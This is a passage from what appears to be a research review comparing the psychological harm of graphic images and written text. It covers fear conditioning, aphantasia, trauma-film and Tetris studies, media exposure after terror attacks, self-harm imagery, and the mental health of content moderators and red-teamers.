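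Burleigh and colleagues' other experiments help separate these explanations. In the second, people received shocks when they looked at the threat pattern but not when they imagined it. They still sweated more when imagining the patterns than when looking at them (d = 0.52), but they did not report more fear. In the first, looking and imagining trials both began with a spoken instruction, and people reported more fear of the threat pattern in whichever form, seen or imagined, came with shocks.

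The experiments show that fear can spread between seeing a pattern and imagining it. People who had learned to fear a striped pattern on a screen also reported fear when they imagined it, and those who had learned to fear the imagined pattern reported fear when they saw it, although the skin responses were less consistent. A crash survivor might similarly react to both a drawing of a crash and a paragraph that brings one to mind, but this extrapolates from striped patterns and mild shocks to a much more serious fear. The experiments also did not compare upsetting pictures with upsetting texts, since the stripes were upsetting only because of the shocks and nobody read a description.

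### Losing a fear without picturing it

*Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* (Monzel, Agren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with aphantasia respond to a threat they can only think about. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. It included 30 people with aphantasia and 44 with ordinary imagery. Another 31 people with ordinary imagery stared at a bright screen, which the researchers expected to disrupt their mental images.

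All participants first saw a Christmas bauble and a banana box ten times each, and one of the two always came with a shock. They then heard instructions to imagine each object ten times, without shocks. Psychologists call any fading of fear during this stage imaginal extinction.

People with aphantasia had a measurable skin response on an average of 6.7 of the ten trials with the threatening object. At first they responded more strongly to that object than to the safe one, but by the end they no longer did. The other groups responded in much the same way. So people can respond to a threat, and learn to stop responding, by thinking about it without picturing it. This is further evidence against Lang's claim that only imagery affects the body.

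The result is less certain than the term "registered report" may suggest. Monzel and colleagues had planned to exclude people who did not follow the instructions or did not learn the fear clearly enough. That would have left only 16 people with aphantasia, so they dropped the rule for the main analysis. The bright screen also did not make people's mental images clearly less vivid, so the comparison depends mainly on the aphantasia group.

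People with aphantasia sweat at the thought of a banana box but not at a story about a shark, possibly because the shocks were real. Participants knew that more might come, so remembering which object went with the shocks may have been enough to make them nervous. The shark could not hurt them, so the story may have needed imagery to feel real. No experiment has tested this explanation, but if it is right, text can still frighten people with aphantasia when it is about a danger they believe in.

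Like the work with striped patterns, the work with the bauble and the box does not test premise 2. Monzel and colleagues compared people with different imagery who were all thinking about the same harmless objects. They did not compare an upsetting picture with an upsetting text.

### How much control the reader has

A reader can slow down, skim, stop or try to picture less. Usée and colleagues recorded individual readings of the negative passages at speeds from 133 to 1,263 words a minute. At those speeds, a 90-word passage takes from about 40 seconds down to about 4, and someone who took 4 seconds had almost certainly skimmed.

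A picture gives the viewer less time to decide whether to keep looking. In the same study, people viewing a negative photograph looked at about 11 points in three seconds. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* cites studies in which emotional faces activated the amygdala even when people were unaware of seeing them. A viewer may therefore begin to react before deciding to look away, though a frightened face is much simpler to take in than a crash scene with several victims.

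Readers may use their control to protect themselves, but this is still a conjecture. Usée and colleagues measured reading speed but not the reasons for it, and the fastest readers may just have been bored. Picturing less is also harder than it sounds, as the verbal group in the 2006 follow-up showed.

Text does not always give a warning either. A paragraph about a crash may not mention the dead child until the final sentence, after the reader has already imagined the rest of the scene. A writer can prepare readers by mentioning the death at the start, but a picture shows everything at once unless someone crops or covers part of it.

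Doctors face this problem in practice when patients can look up their own medical photographs. *Visible Light Imaging* (2022), a white paper on medical photography, recommends labelling gruesome images with a written description, so that patients can decide whether to look and prepare themselves if they do. The advice assumes that most patients would find it easier to read "open abdominal wound" than to see their own. That is plausible, but it is a professional judgement rather than an experimental result.

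## Which medium leaves more intrusive memories

Testing premise 3, that pictures leave more intrusive memories than text does, requires evidence from the days after people see or read something. Experiments that measure immediate changes in sweating or mood can't provide it. But psychologists have a standard method for studying intrusive memories, and a few have used it to compare words with moving pictures.

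### From the film to the diary

In the trauma film paradigm, healthy volunteers watch distressing footage and record their intrusive memories of it, usually for a week. *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* (Lau-Zhu, Holmes and Porcheret, 2018) traces the method to work by Horowitz and Lazarus in the 1960s.

Researchers first screen out people the footage might harm. Daniels, Thielemann and Borg (2024), in *Can Listening to a Verbal Trauma Report Induce Intrusions?*, replaced the film with a spoken report but otherwise kept the same method. They excluded anyone with a history of depression, panic disorder, PTSD or a road accident, among other criteria. Of the 256 people who began the online screening, 120 met at least one exclusion criterion. Results from such samples may not hold for crash survivors, who are among the people most likely to be troubled by a crash scene.

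The volunteers who remain then watch scenes of death or serious injury, often the aftermath of real car crashes, and rate their mood and anxiety before and after. For the next week they keep a paper or online diary of every moment from the film that comes to mind unbidden. In many studies they also note whether it came as an image, a thought or both. Researchers usually check the descriptions against the film so that they don't count memories of other crashes.

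Some studies add a provocation task when the volunteers return a week later. The volunteers look at stills from harmless moments in the film, then let their minds wander for two minutes and press a key whenever a memory of the film intrudes. Everyone gets the same reminders and the same amount of time, whereas during the diary week one person may drive past an accident and another may forget to make entries.

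In *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Clark and Mackay (2015) report that participants usually have five to six intrusive memories in the week, based on 16 studies with 458 participants. Most people have at least one. The memories tend to fade within the week, which makes the method ethically acceptable but limits what we can learn from it about lasting harm.

People with PTSD rarely relive a whole event. They typically relive three or four separate moments, which clinicians call hotspots. Clark and Mackay describe a woman whose mugger held a knife to her neck outside her house. They suggest she might have one intrusive image of the knife and another of her daughter's crying face at the door. The daughter's face was upsetting because of who she was and what she might have seen. A stranger's face in a generated picture has no such meaning for the viewer, although a still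 picture may seem well suited to becoming this kind of memory because it already shows a single moment.

How researchers define an intrusive memory can also bias comparisons towards pictures. Clark and Mackay say researchers tell participants to record mental images, meaning pictures, sounds or bodily sensations. If a paragraph mostly leaves people with unwanted thoughts, such as "she must have had children", a diary limited to mental images will miss them. A fair comparison of the two media has to count both images and thoughts.

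### Why the theory favours pictures

Dual representation theory is one reason to expect premise 3 to be true. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of cognitive interventions* (Asselbergs, van Bentum and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in this theory, people form two records of an event in parallel. The sensory record holds sights, sounds, smells and the emotions of the moment. The contextual record holds where the event happened, how it relates to the person and how it fits into a story.

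In an ordinary memory, the sensory and contextual records are connected, so someone who pictures a crash also knows that it happened last year and is over. Extreme distress can leave a strong sensory record, a weak contextual one and a poor connection between them. A reminder such as a red car may then bring back the sight of the crash without its context, and the person feels as if it were happening again.

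Text supplies plenty of context but nothing to see, so the theory in its strictest form predicts that people who read about a crash will have thoughts about it but few intrusive images. The prediction is weaker for readers who imagine the scene vividly, because they may create a sensory record of their own. A picture with no caption, by contrast, shows a woman's injuries in detail without explaining who she is or whether she survived.

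Some experiments fit the idea of separate records. In *Intrusive images and intrusive thoughts as different phenomena*, Hagenaars, Brewin and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether images and thoughts respond to the same influences. In the first, people who kept still during an aversive film later had more intrusive images than people who were free to move, but no more intrusive verbal thoughts. In the second, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, a film of car crashes led to more intrusive images than a neutral film, but the number of verbal thoughts again did not differ. People who felt more anxious and horrified after the crash film also tended to have more intrusive images, but these feelings were not linked to verbal thoughts.

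Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory. Clark and Mackay's group scanned people's brains while they watched a trauma film. Memory-related areas appeared more active during scenes that later came back as intrusive memories than during scenes that did not, although the theory suggests that people store the context of intrusive scenes poorly. The theory is also about extreme distress, so a generated picture that makes someone wince for a moment may not disrupt memory in this way.

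Describing a terrible scene to themselves may not protect people much from intrusive memories of it, although it should help if poor context is the problem. *Words and images*, a review of experiments on intrusive memories, concludes that encouraging verbal processing can make them less frequent, while encouraging visual processing can make them either more or less frequent. But in *The influence of verbalization versus imagery on trauma memory*, volunteers watched several trauma films and were told to put each clip into words, picture it or let their minds wander, and the three groups did not differ in how many intrusive memories they had.

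### Intrusive images from words

Krans, Näring and colleagues (2009), in *I see what you're saying*, tested whether people can develop intrusive images without watching a film. They played a spoken report of a traumatic event to 86 people, who later had intrusive visual images of scenes they had never seen. One group only listened, a second shaped plasticine while listening, and a third did a speech task that kept them from talking to themselves silently. Both tasks reduced the number of intrusive memories.

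In a later experiment, *Eyewitness or earwitness* (2011), Krans and others compared listeners with people who watched a depiction of the same event. Daniels and colleagues report that the two groups had similar numbers of intrusive memories in the following week.

That result is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 3, and it counts against the premise. But the evidence is weaker because the number of intrusive memories varies so much from person to person. In the study by Daniels and colleagues, the standard deviation in the group that only listened was about as large as the average, which means that a few people had many intrusive memories and others had hardly any. When counts vary this much, a small study can easily miss a difference of one memory a week.

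Daniels and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment with the original recording, which lasts just under 12 minutes. In it, a journalist dictates notes on the aftermath of four road accidents, with noise in the background. Each scene starts by briefly introducing the people involved and what happened to them. Some of the 61 participants only listened, while the others also modelled cubes and pyramids from clay with their hands hidden from view.

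The group that only listened averaged 3.48 intrusive memories in the week, and the group that modelled clay averaged 2.17. Words can therefore leave intrusive memories in people with no history of PTSD or road accidents. The listening group's average is lower than the usual five to six for films, but the film figure comes from different studies with different volunteers.

The effect of the clay is much less certain. Daniels and colleagues had planned for 102 participants, and they used a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction. The difference would not have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. In the provocation task a week later, the clay group had more intrusive memories than the other group (4.67 versus 3.17). Daniels and colleagues suspect that this task may prompt ordinary recall instead of intrusive memories, since people's scores on it were almost unrelated to their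 diaries.

The clay did not make the report less upsetting at the time. State anxiety rose from 36.1 to 42.7 in the group that only listened and from 32.4 to 41.1 in the clay group. Krans and colleagues had also found that anxiety rose equally in all their groups, even though the groups later had different numbers of intrusive memories.

Dissociation is feeling detached or as if one's surroundings are unreal. Among those who only listened, the people whose dissociation increased most during the report recorded the most intrusive memories in their diaries. Changes in anxiety and mood did not predict how many they recorded.

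### The instruction to picture the scene

Daniels and colleagues told all participants to imagine the accidents they heard described as if seeing them through their own eyes. The participants first practised by imagining a lemon, then listened with their eyes closed. Krans and colleagues had given similar instructions in the original experiment. These studies therefore show that words can leave intrusive images in people who deliberately imagine what the words describe.

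Unlike the listeners, a person who reads a chatbot's account of a crash isn't told to imagine it. Most readers probably picture some of it anyway, as people in the verbal groups of earlier experiments did, but less vividly and with less effort. If so, they would have fewer intrusive memories than the listeners, though these results don't show how many fewer. Daniels and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group that isn't told to imagine the events, which would be the most useful addition for understanding the effects of text.

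The recording also differs from a paragraph on a screen in ways that probably make it more powerful. It has a human voice and background noise, it lasts nearly 12 minutes, and listeners cannot skim it. But a user who spends an evening writing a violent story with a chatbot may read for much longer and care about the characters.

### A burning car in virtual reality

Virtual reality produced more intrusive images than a spoken script in a 2018 experiment by Schweizer, Renner and colleagues (*Psychophysiological reactivity, coping behaviour and intrusive memories upon multisensory Virtual Reality*). In both versions, the participant is approaching a parked car in an underground car park when there is a loud explosion and the lights fade. Another car is burning, and an injured man is crying for help.

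The 66 people in the virtual reality group saw this in three dimensions through a headset and moved around with a joystick. The other 61 were trained in mental imagery, then listened to a detailed script and imagined the scene with their eyes closed. Both groups heard sounds through headphones and smelled smoke, which the experimenter sprayed into the room. The event lasted about five minutes.

The next day, the virtual reality group reported an average of 2.28 intrusive images, compared with 1.35 in the script group (d ≈ 0.48). The virtual reality group also worried more about these images, rating their worry at 13.1 out of 100, compared with 4.8. They reported more intrusive thoughts (2.63 compared with 1.79), sounds and smells, but these differences could have been due to chance.

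This result supports premise 3, unlike the 2011 comparison of listeners and viewers, even though the conditions favoured the script. The script group had practised imagining and was trying to do it vividly, as few readers of a chatbot's answer would. Schweizer and colleagues suggest that some of the group may still have thought about the script in words, or had no similar past event to draw on.

The difference did not clearly last. A week later, the virtual reality group scored 3.22 for intrusion on a symptom questionnaire and the script group scored 2.61, a difference well within chance. The script group's total symptom score was slightly higher, by an amount also within chance. The questionnaire may have missed a lasting difference, because it measures how much intrusive memories trouble people, not how many they have. At most, the experiment shows that the virtual reality group had more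 intrusive memories for a day.

(The study's full title calls it a crossover study, but nobody tried both media. Each person went through a calm and a traumatic version of the car park in the same medium, so the comparison of media is between two separate groups.)

An immersive scene is also very different from a still picture. People in virtual reality can turn their heads to see more of the car park, and they have to decide what to do about the injured man. Some sounded the fire alarm or picked up an extinguisher, and they all stayed until they found a way out. They may remember it as something that happened to them. A generated picture of the same fire has no sound, smoke or exit, and the viewer can close it after a second.

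Trauma films seem to leave about as many intrusive memories as virtual reality, judging by earlier work that Schweizer and colleagues cite. Asselbergs and colleagues say that distressing still pictures and audio recordings typically leave fewer than films do. But this does not establish whether still pictures leave more than spoken words. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for a model that generates video or interactive scenes than for one that generates only still pictures.

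### Playing Tetris against a memory

If intrusive memories are mostly images, a task that uses the same mental resources as imagery should make them less frequent. Researchers usually use Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling blocks together. In the procedure described in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, people briefly recall the intrusive moment, then play for about 20 minutes while imagining how each upcoming block would look rotated.

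Lau-Zhu and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers saw a reminder of a trauma film the day after watching it, waited ten minutes and then played Tetris. They had fewer intrusive memories than volunteers who got only the reminder, only the game or neither. Doing something similar before the film made no difference. The game therefore seems to work by interfering with a memory the person has just brought to mind, rather than just by giving them something pleasant to do.

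Asselbergs and colleagues pooled 52 comparisons from 41 film experiments. The interventions included visual tasks such as Tetris, verbal tasks, and exercises in which people imagined the film differently. Together, they reduced intrusive memories by a moderate amount (g = −0.46, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and Daniels and colleagues report that correcting for this bias reduces the pooled effect to −0.23. If the number of intrusive memories varied as much as it did among the listeners in Daniels and colleagues' own study, that would be a reduction of less than one a week.

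In this analysis, visual tasks reliably reduced intrusive memories and verbal tasks did not, which fits the view that the memories are mainly visual. *Effects of visuospatial and verbal processing on traumatic intrusions* explains that dual representation theory also led some researchers to predict that a verbal task after the film would increase intrusive memories, presumably because it interferes with the contextual record. The 14 comparisons with verbal tasks showed no significant effect in either direction.

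The speech task in the experiment by Krans and colleagues reduced intrusive memories, as the plasticine did. Any demanding task may help if people do it while the upsetting material is playing, because they take in less of it. Daniels and colleagues think that distraction probably explains their result, since people in the clay group said they had paid less attention to the report. The clay group also pictured the accidents about as vividly as the others did, which would be unexpected if the clay had blocked their imagery.

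The effects are much larger in people with intrusive memories of real events. *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, reports a trial in British health-care staff who had been through traumatic events at work during the COVID-19 pandemic, most often the death of a patient. All had at least three intrusive memories a week, and half had ten or more. The trial assigned 40 of them to recall an intrusive image and then play Tetris, 39 to listen to Mozart and 20 to continue any treatment they already had.

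Four weeks later, the median number of weekly intrusive memories was 0.5 in the Tetris group and 5.0 in each of the other two groups. After 24 weeks, it was zero in the Tetris group and three in the others. Expectations are unlikely to explain the difference, because the Mozart group had more faith in their treatment before starting than the Tetris group did.

The main weakness is missing data. Only 26 of the 40 people in the Tetris group provided results for the fourth week, compared with 31 of the 39 in the music group. If people left because the game wasn't helping them, the remaining results overstate its benefit. Beckenstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they filled the gaps with group averages, but that assumes the people who left were doing as well as those who stayed.

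Earlier trials had similar results. In *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention*, intensive care staff who had used the game had a median of one intrusive memory in the fourth week, compared with ten among those still waiting to use it. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* describes a Swedish trial of 41 emergency patients in which the game group had 48% fewer intrusive memories after a week than people who had listened to a podcast. However, much of this research comes from one group. Beckenstrom and colleagues mention only one study of PTSD patients from outside that group, and they also found a crossover trial in which the game had no effect.

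These trials suggest that intrusive memories are visual, but they don't show that pictures cause more of them than text does. The health-care staff had been in the room with dying patients rather than seeing pictures or reading descriptions of them. Tetris also takes more effort than listening to Mozart, so part of its advantage may come from the effort rather than from its being visual. And if the clay task did reduce intrusive memories of a spoken report, a visual task can work on memories that began as words.

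### Intrusive memories without a mind's eye

Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2023), in *Fewer intrusive memories in aphantasia*, showed a trauma film to people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, and to people with ordinary imagery. Those with aphantasia had fewer intrusive memories, both straight after the film and in a diary over the following week. Their intrusive memories were mostly verbal, while those of people with ordinary imagery were mostly visual.

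People with aphantasia responded normally to frightening photographs. If they respond normally to films too, they react like anyone else while watching but have fewer intrusive memories afterwards. A model's drawing of a crash might then upset them as much as it upsets other people but leave them with fewer intrusive memories.

Among people who have mental imagery, its vividness also seems to matter. Lau-Zhu and colleagues describe a study of 67 people in which those with more vivid imagery had more intrusive memories of a film, both in the laboratory and in a five-day diary. Neuroscience News reports a survey of 806 adults who had been through trauma, in which those with more vivid visual imagery had more symptoms of PTSD. Both results are correlations, and in the survey the trauma could have affected people's imagery, rather than their imagery affecting their symptoms.

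Aphantasia does not appear to protect people from PTSD. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) asked 267 people with aphantasia and 203 people of similar average age with ordinary imagery about their reactions to stressful life events. The two groups had similar total scores on a checklist of PTSD symptoms.

The people with aphantasia reported slightly fewer intrusive memories, but the difference was not significant once Dawes and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked. The difference was clearer in a second comparison, with 193 psychology students. But the students were about 15 years younger on average and included more women, and Dawes and colleagues think this may explain why they had more intrusive memories. A larger survey, of 2,815 people, also found that aphantasia does not protect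 against PTSD, according to Aphantasia Network's *Mental Health Breakthrough*.

Surveys like these can't show how people with and without imagery would respond to the same event. Ale and Burns (2024), in *Aphantasia and alexithymia predict complex PTSD symptoms*, point out that people with PTSD tend to have been through more trauma and to find it harder to identify their own emotions, and that both may also be true of people with aphantasia. Such differences could hide any protection that comes from having no mental images.

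Alternatively, the harm may take a different form. In the main comparison by Dawes and colleagues, people with aphantasia reported slightly more negative changes in mood and thinking, such as blaming themselves for what happened, although this difference was not significant after the correction either. If the pattern is real, people may have fewer intrusive images without suffering less. A developer that judged its model's pictures and text only by how many intrusive images they left would then underestimate the harm to people troubled mainly by their thoughts.

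## Graphic images in news, social media and moderation work

Volunteers in a trauma film experiment watch upsetting footage once, for a few minutes, after researchers have screened out anyone it might harm. After a real attack nobody screens the audience, and some people watch for hours every day. A group at the University of California, Irvine, led by Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver, has surveyed Americans after several attacks to see how those viewers fare. (Holman is not the Emily Holmes who ran many of the imagery experiments.)

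### Hours of coverage after September 11 and Boston

Silver, Holman and colleagues, in *Mental- and physical-health effects of acute exposure to media images*, surveyed 2,189 Americans one to three weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and 1,322 of them again at the start of the Iraq War. People who watched four or more hours of television a day about either event were more likely to have symptoms of acute stress, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to Media Images of Traumatic Events May Be Harmful*. This held after the researchers adjusted for mental health before the attacks and for earlier trauma. Frequent early viewing of September 11 coverage also predicted post-traumatic stress symptoms and physical health problems two to three years later.

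In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 people two to four weeks later, including extra participants from Boston and New York. Participants reported how many hours a day they had spent on coverage in the week after the bombing, and rated 30 symptoms, such as feeling on edge or trying not to think about the attack. The average total score was 43, on a scale from 30 to 180.

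People who spent six or more hours a day on coverage of the bombing scored about 16 points higher than those who spent less than an hour and a half, the equivalent of rating 16 of the 30 symptoms one step higher. Direct exposure to the bombing added about 6 points, which led to headlines such as The Conversation's *Media more stressful for some than witnessing Boston bombs*.

The headline overstates the finding. About 10% of the sample counted as having "direct exposure", but only about 1%, or 53 people, had been at or near the site. Most of the others had someone close to them there. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether six hours of coverage is worse than seeing a bomb go off. Only 4.5% of the sample met the criteria for high acute stress.

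Hours of coverage also don't measure exposure to pictures. Holman and colleagues added together television, radio, print, online news and social media, so an hour of radio counted as much as an hour of video. Someone who read the news on a phone for an hour with the television on could report two hours, and some totals reached 33 hours a day.

### Separating bloody pictures from hours

In *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* (2020), Holman, Garfin, Silver and Pauline Lubens used the Boston survey to ask whether what people see matters, as well as how long they watch. Participants had also reported how often they saw bloody pictures of the bombing, and 3,598 of them completed another survey six months later.

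The more often participants had seen bloody pictures, the more acute stress they had in the first weeks. More frequent exposure was also linked to more post-traumatic stress symptoms, more fear of future terrorism and more difficulty functioning in daily life six months later. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), a review of this research, reports that the six-month results held after adjusting for the amount of coverage, so among people who reported the same number of hours, those who had seen more bloody pictures still tended to be worse off.

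This is the best evidence from daily life that the content of pictures matters, but most people had hardly any symptoms. The six-month survey used four questions to score post-traumatic stress from 4 to 20, and the average in a closely overlapping sample was 5.1. Holman was also cautious, saying in UC Irvine's *New study deepens understanding of effects of media exposure to collective trauma* (2019) that the findings could inform decisions at large media outlets "if corroborated".

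Adjusting for viewing hours is also only as accurate as people's reports of those hours. Suppose two people both report four hours a day, but one watched for six and the other for two. The first probably saw more bloody pictures and, if long viewing is harmful, has more symptoms. The analysis would then link bloody pictures to symptoms even if the pictures had no effect. People who were still upset weeks later may also have remembered seeing more blood, which could create a similar bias.

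The comparison is between people who saw more bloody pictures and people who saw fewer, so even if the pictures cause the symptoms, it does not show that they are more harmful than text. Someone who saw many photographs of the injured may also have read more detailed accounts of their injuries. The result would support a stricter rule on gore in both media as much as a stricter rule on pictures alone. Holman and colleagues list as open questions whether written depictions of violence are also linked to symptoms and which format has the strongest link.

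A picture's content may matter more than its medium. *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder* reports that, after Typhoon Hato, people who had viewed drowning victims had more symptoms of PTSD, while those who had seen pictures of heroic acts or more information about the storm had fewer. Another study found that heroic pictures made no difference after September 11.

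### Video, sound and news anchors

*The Role of Graphic Sounds and Images of a Mass Violence Event* (Redmond, 2019), a doctoral dissertation from the same group, came closer to comparing media. The first part divided the Boston coverage into video with sound, radio, and visual coverage without sound. In the first weeks, more time with any of the three was associated with more acute stress. Six months later, time with either type of visual coverage still predicted post-traumatic stress symptoms, but time with radio did not after Redmond accounted for the other two. After about 18 months, only video with sound predicted general distress.

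The survey can't separate the effects of pictures from those of text, because its category of visual coverage without sound combined photographs with newspapers and text updates on social media. Text may have contributed to the six-month result, so the result isn't clear evidence that pictures have longer-lasting effects than words.

Redmond then ran an experiment that randomly assigned 321 students to four groups. Three groups were given a clip of almost six minutes, made from broadcast news footage of five attacks. About 37 seconds of the clip showed bodies, blood or similarly graphic content. One group watched it with sound, one watched it silently and one only listened to it. The fourth group watched news anchors and politicians discuss the same attacks without graphic descriptions.

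| What students saw or heard | Average distress (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Video with sound | 83.5 |
| Silent video | 81.2 |
| Sound only | 76.2 |
| Anchors talking | 69.8 |

Both video groups were significantly more distressed than the group that watched the anchors (d ≈ 0.64 for video with sound). Students were randomly assigned to groups, so this difference can't be due to anxious people choosing more graphic coverage. The gap between silent video and sound alone was much smaller, at 5 points (d ≈ 0.25), and Redmond does not report it as significant. But students who watched video with sound reported more fear of future mass violence than those who only listened.

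The anchors are a poor substitute for a graphic text, however, because they left out the injuries that the video showed, so the experiment changed the content along with the medium. An anchor describing the bodies in detail would have been a better test of premise 2. Even so, the anchors' average of almost 70 out of 100 suggests that much of the distress comes simply from hearing about the attacks.

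### Whether distress leads people to the coverage

In 2014, Holman and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation of the Boston results was that coverage upsets people and that people who are upset turn to coverage. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, tested this with 4,165 people from the Boston survey, using four surveys over three years. The last survey began five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

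Thompson and colleagues found that people who spent more hours on coverage of the Boston bombing had more post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later. Those with more symptoms worried more about the future two years after the bombing. After the Orlando shooting, people who had reported more symptoms or more worry spent more hours on the news and had more acute stress. News exposure and distress therefore seem to increase each other, although the study measured hours of coverage and not how graphic it was.

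If people who watch a graphic video are in a worse state than others afterwards, the video may not be the reason. Redmond cites research in which about a quarter of a national sample had watched at least part of a video of an Islamic State beheading. According to Holman and colleagues, those who watched were more likely to have experienced violence themselves and were more afraid of terrorism.

Sympathy with the victims could also explain some of the link. The Pulse shooting took place during Latin night at a gay nightclub. Holman and colleagues report that LGBTQ+ and Hispanic people had more acute stress afterwards, and that their greater exposure to coverage explained only part of the difference. A person who identifies with the victims has reason to follow the news closely and to be distressed by it.

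Following people over time helps with some of these problems. Symptoms in October cannot have caused someone to watch the news in April. Before the bombing, the researchers also had records of people's television habits and of whether a doctor had diagnosed them with anxiety or depression. Adjusting for these made little difference, so the results are probably not just due to heavy viewers or people with those diagnoses. But the records did not cover PTSD, and 28% of participants had no mental health record. The researchers filled in these missing records using data from similar people.

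These surveys still can't rule out that the people most shaken in the first hours both watched more and recovered more slowly. The September 11 research partly addresses this, because early viewing predicted an increase in symptoms over three years even after the researchers adjusted for acute stress. However, they measured that stress one to three weeks after the attacks, when people had already seen a lot of coverage, so they had no measure of how shaken people were before they started watching.

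Findings also differ on who is most affected. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* reports that, seven months after the Paris attacks of November 2015, time spent on coverage was linked to symptoms mainly in people who had not been directly exposed. *Threat through the Screen* cites another study in which viewing was a poor predictor of mental health problems among people directly exposed to an attack. In the Boston survey, however, each extra hour of coverage was associated with about 1.5 more points of acute stress in people directly exposed and 1.4 in everyone else. This may be because the survey defined direct exposure loosely, as most of that group had not been near the bombs.

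Much of this research began with television, but people now often come across violent clips in a feed without looking for them. *Silent echoes*, a 2026 paper on mass shootings, proposes treating people exposed through the media as a separate group who may be harmed, alongside victims, their families and their communities. Its evidence includes the surveys from September 11 and the Iraq War, which make harm from shared clips plausible. However, someone who sees a ten-second clip once has had far less exposure than someone who watched four hours of September 11 coverage a day.

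### Pictures of self-harm

Pictures of self-harm can upset viewers and may also lead them to hurt themselves. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026) reports a survey of about 5,280 people, nearly all of whom had a history of self-harm. About 83% had come across such content without searching for it, and 86% were 14 or younger when they first saw it on social media.

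Just over half of respondents (52.8%) said the effect of seeing or sharing this content depended on how they felt at the time, while 34.9% said it worsened their mood and 1.5% said it improved it. Many may therefore find the same material tolerable or even comforting on one day and harmful on another. About three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said they had hurt themselves more severely because of seeing it.

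The last figure is alarming, but it relies on people's own explanations of their behaviour, and the survey covered self-harm content in general, not just pictures. Research on pictures is scarcer. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 studies, only four of which focused on images.

Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017), in *The influence of online images on self-harm*, interviewed 21 people in Wales, aged 16 to 24, who had harmed themselves. Interviewees said they used the internet for self-harm mainly because of the images, not the written exchanges, and that images caused a physical reaction and inspired them to act. This is some of the most direct evidence that pictures affect people more strongly than text. But the study compared images with conversations, which may have been supportive, rather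 than with written descriptions of injuries. People who seek out such pictures may also react differently from those who see one by accident.

Young people in *#BeSeen*, a British study from 2024, worried especially about accidental viewing. One participant said that even when someone has managed to put a problem aside, seeing it online "brings it straight in front of your mind". This resembles how a reminder sets off an intrusive memory, although a written post might do the same.

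If the main danger is that people copy what they see, the case for restricting these pictures does not depend on whether they upset people more than text does. A calm, tidy drawing or a paragraph of instructions could be as dangerous as a bloody drawing if it shows a vulnerable person what to do.

### People who look at disturbing material for a living

Content moderators review posts that users or automated systems have flagged. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. The posts range from harmless spam to violence and sexual abuse.

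Moderation work can be followed by serious illness. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a case of PTSD in a moderator, though a single case can't show how common the problem is. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed a group of moderators for 18 months, but they were in a programme meant to protect their mental health, so their results may not apply to moderators without such support.

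It is also hard to tell which part of the job causes the harm. Moderators see pictures, videos and text in the same shift, work under time pressure and can't stop when they have had enough. Lawyers are a useful comparison because they learn about much of their clients' suffering through words. The 2025 paper on coping styles cites a review that found high rates of secondary trauma (trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering) in legal professionals with traumatised clients. Lawyers may also see photographs, but their experience makes it doubtful that removing pictures would make moderation safe.

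Red-teamers at AI companies do related work, trying to get a model to produce harmful output so that the company can find its weaknesses. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that, unlike moderators, they have to come up with the disturbing material themselves. They then document what the model produced and start again. A red-teamer who tests an image model may therefore imagine a terrible scene and then have to look at it.

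### Why a moderator can have PTSD and a viewer cannot

The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, counts exposure through screens toward a PTSD diagnosis only when it is part of a person's work. A moderator and an ordinary viewer could therefore develop the same symptoms from the same video, but only the moderator could receive the diagnosis.

One argument for this rule is that most people distressed by the news get better. Holman and colleagues report that 17% of Americans outside New York City had acute stress symptoms soon after September 11, and that 6% had high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later. If watching the attacks on television counted as trauma, almost the whole country would have met the first requirement for PTSD. Critics of the manual's earlier edition objected to this kind of dilution.

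The exception for work also has a rationale, since people in these jobs tend to see many graphic images and have little control over what they see.

It is only a rough sign, though. A father who searches through footage of an attack for his missing daughter may see as much as a paid moderator and be far more affected. The September 11 surveys also suggest that some viewers have symptoms for years, and the rule excludes them no matter how severe their symptoms are. They can still receive a different diagnosis, such as adjustment disorder, so the rule doesn't necessarily prevent them from getting treatment.

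The rule also makes it harder to collect evidence against it. Holman and colleagues did not assume that people with high symptom scores after the Boston bombing had acute stress disorder, because the diagnosis then required direct exposure and most of them had not been directly exposed. A survey of viewers can therefore find many people with severe symptoms but no cases of the disorder.

None of this gives developers a reason to treat pictures more strictly than text. The manual's examples of people who qualify include police officers repeatedly exposed to details of child abuse, who may learn those details from written statements as well as photographs.

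## Imagery rescripting and pictures that help

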